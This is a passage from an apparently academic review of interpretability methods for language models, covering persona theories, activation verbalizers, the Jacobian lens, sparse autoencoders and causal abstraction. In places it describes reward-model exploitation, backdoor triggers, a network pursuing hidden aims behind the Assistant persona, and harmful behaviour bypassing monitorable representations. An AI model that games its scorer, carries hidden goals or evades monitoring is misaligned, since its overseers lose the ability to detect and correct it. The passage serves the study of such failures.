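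Language models are harder to study in this way because they have no single task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gave GPT-OSS-20B a destination to reach in a grid world and decoded a map of that world from the model's activations. The map was coarse but showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, and probes could also decode plans several moves long. After the model reasoned in text, its activations carried less of this spatial information and more about the next move. A probe for the destination might therefore work at one moment and fail soon after, even if the agent was still doing the same thing.

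*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that human psychology is a good guide to the goals of language models, which aren't usually given a destination on a grid. A model first learns to predict text, which requires it to simulate many characters, or personas. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this view, it makes sense to describe the Assistant's goals and beliefs in human terms, as readers do with a character in a novel, even if those terms don't fit the underlying network.

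The proposal explains why training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that training favours the sort of character who would write such code, and this character may be malicious in other ways. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the broader change doesn't occur. They also cite an SAE feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls the harmful behaviour and is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's pretraining text.

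If this is right, interpretability based on human concepts has good prospects for language models. Dangerous behaviour would come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, and researchers could use human examples to find them. But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may be biased, because representations that a model reuses from its early training may be easier to interpret than those it develops later. Researchers would then find mostly the familiar ones. The proposal is also hard to refute, because Marks and colleagues attribute some strikingly unhuman mistakes to a model failing to simulate a human-like character. That explanation may well be true, but it means such mistakes don't count against the proposal.

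The opposing view compares the model to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. On this view, the underlying network has its own aims, which may be inscrutable, and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those aims. Pierucci and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues present this view as a hypothesis, to ask how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. Networks can develop goal-directed behaviour without human characters to imitate, as AlphaZero did. But language models given text outside a conversation usually continue it. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

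Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. When the model completed the user's sentence announcing the result, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the model usually favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while the version without Assistant training was close to even. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice, which is evidence against a strict separation between a neutral simulator and its character, although the preference itself is easy to understand.

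### Preferences without a location

*Utility Engineering* (2025) analyses language models' choices across many scenarios and tests whether a single utility function fits them. If a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and A to C, utility scores of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce all three choices. If it preferred C to A instead, no set of scores would work. The paper reports that models' preferences become more coherent as they become more capable, and treats this as a sign of emerging value systems.

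A good fit is useful for prediction, and on Dennett's view nothing more is necessary. But the scores summarize choices without identifying the mechanism that produces them. The Assistant's settled character could produce coherent choices, and so could a model that had learned which outcomes people usually prefer. Even if a probe could read the scores from the model's activations, that would not show that the model used them. The scores also cover only options that someone thought to describe. If a model's goals depended on a difference that no description mentioned, its choices could look coherent, or merely noisy, without revealing that difference.

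### Systems with no separate goal

Some systems reach an outcome reliably without representing it. In a maze without loops, like those that Mini and colleagues used, a mouse that always keeps its right side against a wall will eventually pass through every open square and find the cheese. No activation needs to record where the cheese is. The mouse would score low for pursuing cheese, because at a fork it turns away from the cheese about as often as towards it. Whether "keep the wall on the right" is a goal or just a rule is largely a question of wording, but the mouse would score high for it if researchers included it among the candidates.

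A language model could have a similar tendency. Marks and colleagues imagine training one to keep users engaged. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one keeps the user talking. None of the personas would want to hold the user's attention, so a search for that desire in the Assistant would find nothing. Measuring behaviour over many conversations could still reveal the pattern.

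Researchers using the internal methods would see such cases only as failures. A probe for the cheese would find nothing in the wall-following mouse, and editing what the mouse registers about walls would change its path without sending it to any consistent place. The probe would also find nothing in a mouse steering towards a kind of place the researchers had no label for. To tell these mice apart, researchers would have to change many features of the maze and see whether each mouse kept finding new routes to places with something in common, even if the researchers could not yet say what.

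## Large language models: what descriptions in words leave out

Language models learn by predicting human writing, which is easier if they pick up the distinctions that people make in it. Prediction also requires information that few writers think about, such as how many characters are already on a line. In 2026, researchers published two methods that describe a model's activations in words without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. Both methods find much that people recognise but leave part of each activation undescribed.

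### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary of an SAE with ordinary language. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training makes the following quantity small:

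loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's text, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The bars stand for the distance between the two. To make the result easier to read, the researchers convert it into the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that returned the average activation, h̄, for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the activations is 0.5 to h̄ and 0.15 to their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

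The verbalizer starts as a copy of a language model that has never received an activation in place of a word, so its first descriptions are nonsense. The researchers therefore first have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and summarise the information a language model would need to predict the next word. They train the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

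In the second stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write ones that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. After training, the pairs of verbalizer and reconstructor explain 60–80% of the variance.

Nobody has to label activations for particular concepts, but the summaries still supply a starting vocabulary. The instructions for writing the summaries suggested looking for things like grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

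The descriptions can reveal things that researchers would not have thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

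The researchers also tested whether a description captures something the model uses. Given the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". However, the intervention worked cleanly only about half the time.

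### False details and private codes

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general topic were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same as the reconstructions improved.

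Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims on the right topic contributed more than unrelated ones, perhaps because they still move the reconstruction in roughly the right direction. Researchers can check all these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way, so they don't know how often those are false.

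Good reconstruction doesn't force a description to have its ordinary meaning, because nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Suppose the verbalizer replaced every description z with a different text, π(z), and the reconstructor learned to reverse the replacement:

R′(π(z)) = R(z)

The reconstructions and the loss would not change. For example, "The sea is calm" could stand for Russian. In early experiments that skipped the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained went up.

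Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes in the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they don't depend much on the exact wording. However, this test would miss a familiar phrase that the two networks consistently use for something else. Suppose "legal contract" had come to stand for a category that also includes certain recipes and chess openings. A French translation would still mention a legal contract, and the reconstructor would recover the same activation. Someone who noticed "legal contract" in the description of a recipe would probably take it for another false detail.

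Some information may never appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even if other tools can detect it.

### A direction for every word

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look only for what a model is ready to say. Their Jacobian lens gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. To find these directions, they calculate how a tiny change to an activation would affect the final layer at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 texts:

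J = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h(t), over all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final layer's activation at position t′. J is a grid of numbers. Each entry records how much one number in the final activation changes, on average, when one number in the earlier activation increases slightly. The lens uses this grid in place of all the layers in between:

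token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's matrix for turning a final activation into a score for each token. Norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each row of W × J is the direction for one token. Because J is an average over many contexts, it mostly reflects the model's general readiness to mention something, and much less how the model uses a concept in any one text.

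Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and the direction for "spider" is (0.5, 1) and the direction for "ant" is (1, 0.5). If we leave out the rescaling, the activation (1, 3) scores 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 for "spider" and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for "ant". Researchers can also write the activation as a multiple of one direction plus a multiple of the other, then swap the two multiples. This turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), which scores 2.5 for "spider" and 3.5 for "ant".

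Gurnee and colleagues made this exchange in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, such exchanges produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

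A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a sum of enough token directions could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that a sum of only a few can build:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, where none of the a's is negative

The v's are token directions, and k is usually at most 25, about the number meaningfully active at once. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. Only a small fraction of SAE features had directions aligned with the J-space, and most of the others dealt with grammar and low-level bookkeeping.

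The J-space part of a concept's vector is small but has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers calculated a vector for each concept from the model's activations on requests such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept. They split each vector into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category such as sports and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two items put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size.

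### What a model can do with those words suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for the words the model was about to output. Even in the strongest version of this test, Sonnet 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero. It also became worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

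Changing a representation can affect a model's output in one task but not in another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Sometimes the relevant words do not appear in the lens. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines. The model must therefore represent line length in some form outside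 the J-space. Since the number of characters in a line is an ordinary human concept, a representation can be outside the J-space without being alien.

It could still make a representation hard to monitor. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training reinforced that behaviour until it became automatic.

### The limits of a vocabulary

The lens can return only single tokens. In one test it returned "black" where the model was apparently representing blackmail. Gurnee and colleagues made another version that covers about 12,700 common words, including words that take several tokens. This version returned "blackmail", but it can return only words on its list. At some positions, the highest-ranking tokens make no sense to the researchers. These tokens could be noise, fragments of concepts without a single-token name, or real content that nobody recognised.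 Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. Nanda considers it strong evidence that language models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and sees the lens as a useful approximation of that memory. The lens probably misses some concepts and falsely detects others, so Nanda recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

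The review also considers a simpler explanation of the intervention results. "France" and "Paris" might share a direction for Frenchness, so that swapping "France" for another country would change the answer "Paris" directly. In that case, swapping the intermediate concept (here, the country) and swapping the answer should work about equally well at the same layers. Instead, swapping the intermediate concept works much better in the middle layers, as expected if the model has not yet computed the answer there.

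Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia replicated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Soon afterwards it showed "song" or "poem". The Chinese tokens tended to appear where the genre or context of a text was unclear, and pushing activations away from them made the model worse at identifying the genre or context. These results are preliminary, and the intervention may have disrupted the model in other ways. But the lens could not have shown these phrases in a model whose vocabulary splits each of them into several tokens, even if that model represented the same thing.

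### What sparse autoencoders leave over

An SAE doesn't need a word for each direction, so it might capture what the lens misses. But it doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, and researchers call the part it misses dark matter. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear map could predict about half of this error from the original activation. They also found that larger SAEs mostly failed on the same texts as smaller ones.

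Much of the error is therefore systematic, but an error can be systematic without containing a new concept. In the earlier example of SAE training, an entry for French at strength 2 rebuilt the activation (2, 0) exactly, with a loss of 0.2. At strength 1.95, the loss would be 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975, so training moves toward the slightly inaccurate reconstruction. The resulting error is perfectly predictable and contains only a little more of "French".

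An SAE can also divide a shape into pieces, as with the circle for the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) showed, through interventions on this circle and a similar one for months, that two language models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Claude Haiku 3.5 represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve, and different dictionary entries are active on different stretches of it. A person could label each entry correctly and still not notice that together they represent a single count.

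The pieces also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) broke the entries of a large dictionary into combinations of simpler ones. An entry for Einstein, for example, became "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also contained information that smaller ones lacked. A count of the entries that have no human name would therefore change with the dictionary, even for the same model.

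A dictionary entry that people can easily describe may not reflect anything the model learned, as the SAEs trained on a shuffled protein model showed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found the same problem in language models. Automatic ratings of how well descriptions fitted the entries were similar for trained models and models with random weights. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues trained models on artificial languages with known grammars. Some entries matched properties of the grammar, but changing those entries did not always affect the model's predictions.

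A dictionary can also miss a concept that already has a name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. An SAE trained on general text revealed an entry for chocolate in recipes, but not the broader idea of exploiting the scoring system. A verbalizer trained on similarly general text did mention that idea, but it had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model, which already implicitly encoded some information about the biases.

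### Are neurons already legible?

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was mostly a misreading. A famous example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

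According to Cammarata, most language model neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs started with one input and spread to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues studied a small language model in 2023, their rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

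Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend on where researchers set their thresholds. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it responds to one topic or several depends on which weak activations researchers ignore and whether they count ships and steam engines as one topic. In some small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. The tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

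*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

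The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, which is an easy test. The description "Colorado" would distinguish a passage about Denver from a random passage about cookery, but the test wouldn't show whether the neuron also responds to Utah. Finding texts that strongly activate the neuron is a harder test, but it still doesn't show where the neuron stops responding. A description in human terms could therefore pass both tests even if it only approximates an unfamiliar distinction that the neuron represents.

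inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose about twentyfold. The shares are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, and their figure also leaves out a group of neurons that is always on.

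Other researchers doubt that Cammarata's argument changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, while Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because researchers might be able to describe when most neurons are active and still understand very little about how they combine to produce an answer.

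testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers originally hoped to explain and anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail in exactly those situations.

### What the remainder could be

The methods report very different remainders, partly because they do not measure the same thing:

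| Method | What remains | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language descriptions | 20–40% | variance in activations |
| J-space | at least 90% | variance in activations |
| Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B | 2–4% | neuron poles |

Some of what remains is probably noise, as most of it was in the outputs of the network that learned modular addition. Researchers can test for noise in a language model by removing an undescribed part of its activations and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. They need to check many kinds of text, because removing a part that matters only in rare situations would barely change the average.

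If the predictions get worse, the missing part may be bookkeeping, such as the length of a line or whether a bracket is still open. People can understand this information, but an automatic summary of a passage would rarely mention it. A human concept might also be stored in a form that the method can't read. Days of the week lie on a circle, "blackmail" takes more than one token, and beliefs about a hidden process can fill several dimensions without splitting into separate features.

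The remainder could also include distinctions with no human counterpart. Suppose removing one undescribed direction makes a model worse at predicting legal texts. Researchers might suspect that the direction represents nested brackets in citations, or the difference between an obligation and a permission. If they test both ideas and neither fits, there are still thousands of other human concepts that a lawyer, a linguist or a typesetter might suggest. Pierucci and colleagues' proposal for xeno-interpretability starts from cases like this.

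None of the figures in the table measures how much of a model falls into this last group. Variance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. One tracks the position in the text and has a variance of 99, and the other tracks whether the user is joking and has a variance of 1. A description of only the position would explain 99% of the variance but leave out whether the user is joking. The share of neurons that researchers understand has a different weakness, because it depends on what they count as a single job and on how much of a neuron's activity they ignore.

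A non-human distinction could also be hidden in the part that counts as explained. If a neuron labelled "sentiment" tracks something that usually, but not always, coincides with sentiment, that distinction will not appear in the remainder. The label will work until the model encounters a text that has only one of the two.

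## Why an explanation that fits can still be wrong

Researchers can conclude that a system uses a human concept that plays no part in it, on evidence that looks as good as the evidence for a concept it does use. This is a larger mistake than calling something a sentiment neuron when it tracks something slightly different. It can happen even when people designed the system and it contains no unfamiliar concepts.

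### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in early home computers and an Atari games console. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into control signals and carries it out, for example by adding numbers held in small stores called registers. The researchers wanted to know whether the methods would lead to this description. They simulated all 3,510 transistors and recorded their activity while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

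| Method | What it reported | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | Transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | A few transistors respond strongly to certain levels | The five shown as examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
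| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Using one region's past to predict another's future | Several influences between regions, some of them real | In Pitfall, an obvious influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip carries out instructions |

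The removal experiment is an intervention, so its results are causal. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, and a researcher who knew nothing else might conclude that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have worked better if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, because a game uses too many operations at once.

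Jonas and Kording tested simple versions of these methods, and a chip differs from a brain or a neural network in many ways. The failure is still instructive because every concept needed to describe the chip appears in undergraduate textbooks. Jonas and Kording also say the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers have a standard for testing such guesses about neural networks, called causal abstraction. Someone proposes a simple algorithm, along with a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as an explanation if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm:

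map(network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

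This example adapts two circuits they discuss. Here, 1 means "match" or "yes" and −1 means "no match" or "no". Network A stores a value for whether each pair of shapes matches, then multiplies the two values to get the answer. Network B also stores the value for the first pair, but it computes the answer directly from all four shapes and stores that too. Its output copies the stored answer and does not use the stored value for the first pair.

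| First pair | Second pair | Answer | A stores | B stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| match | no match | no | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| no match | match | no | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| no match | no match | yes | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Both networks give the right answer every time, and a probe for the first verdict would work perfectly on both. We can tell them apart by intervening on the first stored number. We take an input in which both pairs match and replace that number with −1, copied from a run in which the first pair did not match. Both networks then hold (−1, 1). If a network uses the algorithm that compares verdicts, its answer should change to "no". Network A's answer does change, but Network B still answers "yes" because it reads only the second number.

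Researchers repeat such swaps over many inputs and report how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on this task in which researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They found the match after rotating the activation space, which replaces individual neurons with weighted sums of neurons.

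### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

An explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and learned XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. People can describe XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which are different algorithms with the same truth table.

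The researchers first removed parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

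As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four gates didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

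The totals overstate how much these explanations conflict, because many of them place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and a network may contain several copies of it. The first method also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, which shows what the circuit can do alone, not what it contributes to the whole network. But neither point explains how two different algorithms could both match perfectly.

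Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Likewise, if every explanation of a network were equally good for predicting and controlling it, researchers could use whichever they liked. In full-sized models, however, the alternatives aren't always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used to define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

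*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so the problem may be less severe for some behaviours than the tiny networks suggest. However, in the networks that combine shuffles, competing explanations also passed the same intervention tests.

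### When the map does the computing

Network B failed the test because the map was simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm passes the test for almost any network.

The example shows how. Suppose a researcher translates network B's two numbers, p and r, into

(p, p × r)

Multiplying the verdict on the first pair by the final answer gives the verdict on the second pair. With this translation, B appears to store both verdicts, just like A. The researcher repeats the intervention on the input where both pairs match. B holds (1, 1), which translates to (1, 1). Replacing the first number with −1 gives (−1, 1). Reversing the translation gives (−1, −1), which the researcher puts back into the network. B then outputs "no", the result the algorithm gives.

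The same thing happens for every input, so B gets a perfect score even though its output never uses the first verdict. The score is perfect because of the map. To change the first verdict while keeping the second, the map has to calculate a new final answer and write it into the network.

The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
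- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

No information about the input is lost, so the map can in principle recover the whole input from an activation and compute what the algorithm would do. Each output is produced by some activation, so the map can then write in one that gives the required answer. The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which copy in values from other real inputs. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second assumption if their numbers are infinitely precise.

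The experiments did not rely on the fifth assumption. Language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies which name is repeated as the giver, then answers with the other. A neural network used as the map got a perfect score on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

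Results were similar on the task with pairs of shapes, where an untrained network scored over 80% with the most complex map. One other algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small. Training may not find a perfect map even when one exists. But a high score is weak evidence when an untrained network can also get one, as with the SAE descriptions that scored equally well on random models.

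### Limits on the map and tests on new cases

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. No linear map could have made network B pass, because the trick depends on multiplying two stored numbers. But the restriction is hard to justify. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols as arrows, where each arrow's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the position. A linear map would miss this, even though the networks use it. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because a strict limit can hide real representations and a loose one can create false ones. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may account for part of the score themselves.

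Suppose each concept has its own block of numbers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that any reversible change within a block, even a non-linear one, preserves every explanation built on those blocks. Moving blocks to new positions also preserves these explanations if researchers keep track of where each block went. Any other change that mixes blocks breaks at least one such explanation, though others may survive. The map that rescued network B mixes its two numbers, so this result gives a reason to distrust it. But researchers can apply the rule only if they already know which numbers belong together.

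In reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept that network B implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives perfect control over the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what happens in situations that weren't used to fit it. If a child solves the task by comparing two verdicts, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also solve it with arrows. The stored verdicts would be about arrows instead of shapes, but the child would compare them in the same way. A contrived map fitted to shapes gives no reason to expect this.

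Sutter and colleagues tested whether maps trained on some sentences also worked on new ones. The maps scored low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. When the names overlapped, they worked, even in untrained models. A test on new examples of the same kind is therefore too easy.

Interchange accuracy also fails to check the parts an explanation leaves out. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with known explanations, including the MOS 6502, and made deliberately broken versions for comparison. They evaluated more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Interchange accuracy detected the planted faults in only two of six experiments. A new measure, which also makes random changes to the supposedly irrelevant parts, detected them in all six.

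This measure usually needed about 30 interventions, but finding rare errors takes more. If a wrong explanation fails on one input in a hundred, a researcher choosing inputs at random needs about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The measure also takes the map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

Researchers can save effort by choosing interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) do this repeatedly, discarding explanations that fail, until those left predict the same result for every permitted intervention. They tested networks that read handwritten digits whose ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of this kind.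 When the researchers edited individual digits so that colour and shape were no longer correlated, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time.

The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. It guarantees that the surviving explanations are right about the permitted interventions, but only if the true explanation was among the original candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantee could fail without warning, though twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these failures. A list of candidates written in human concepts would leave out any algorithm that uses unfamiliar ones. Random interventions could then show that every candidate was wrong, but they would not supply the missing explanation.

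### Quine's rabbit

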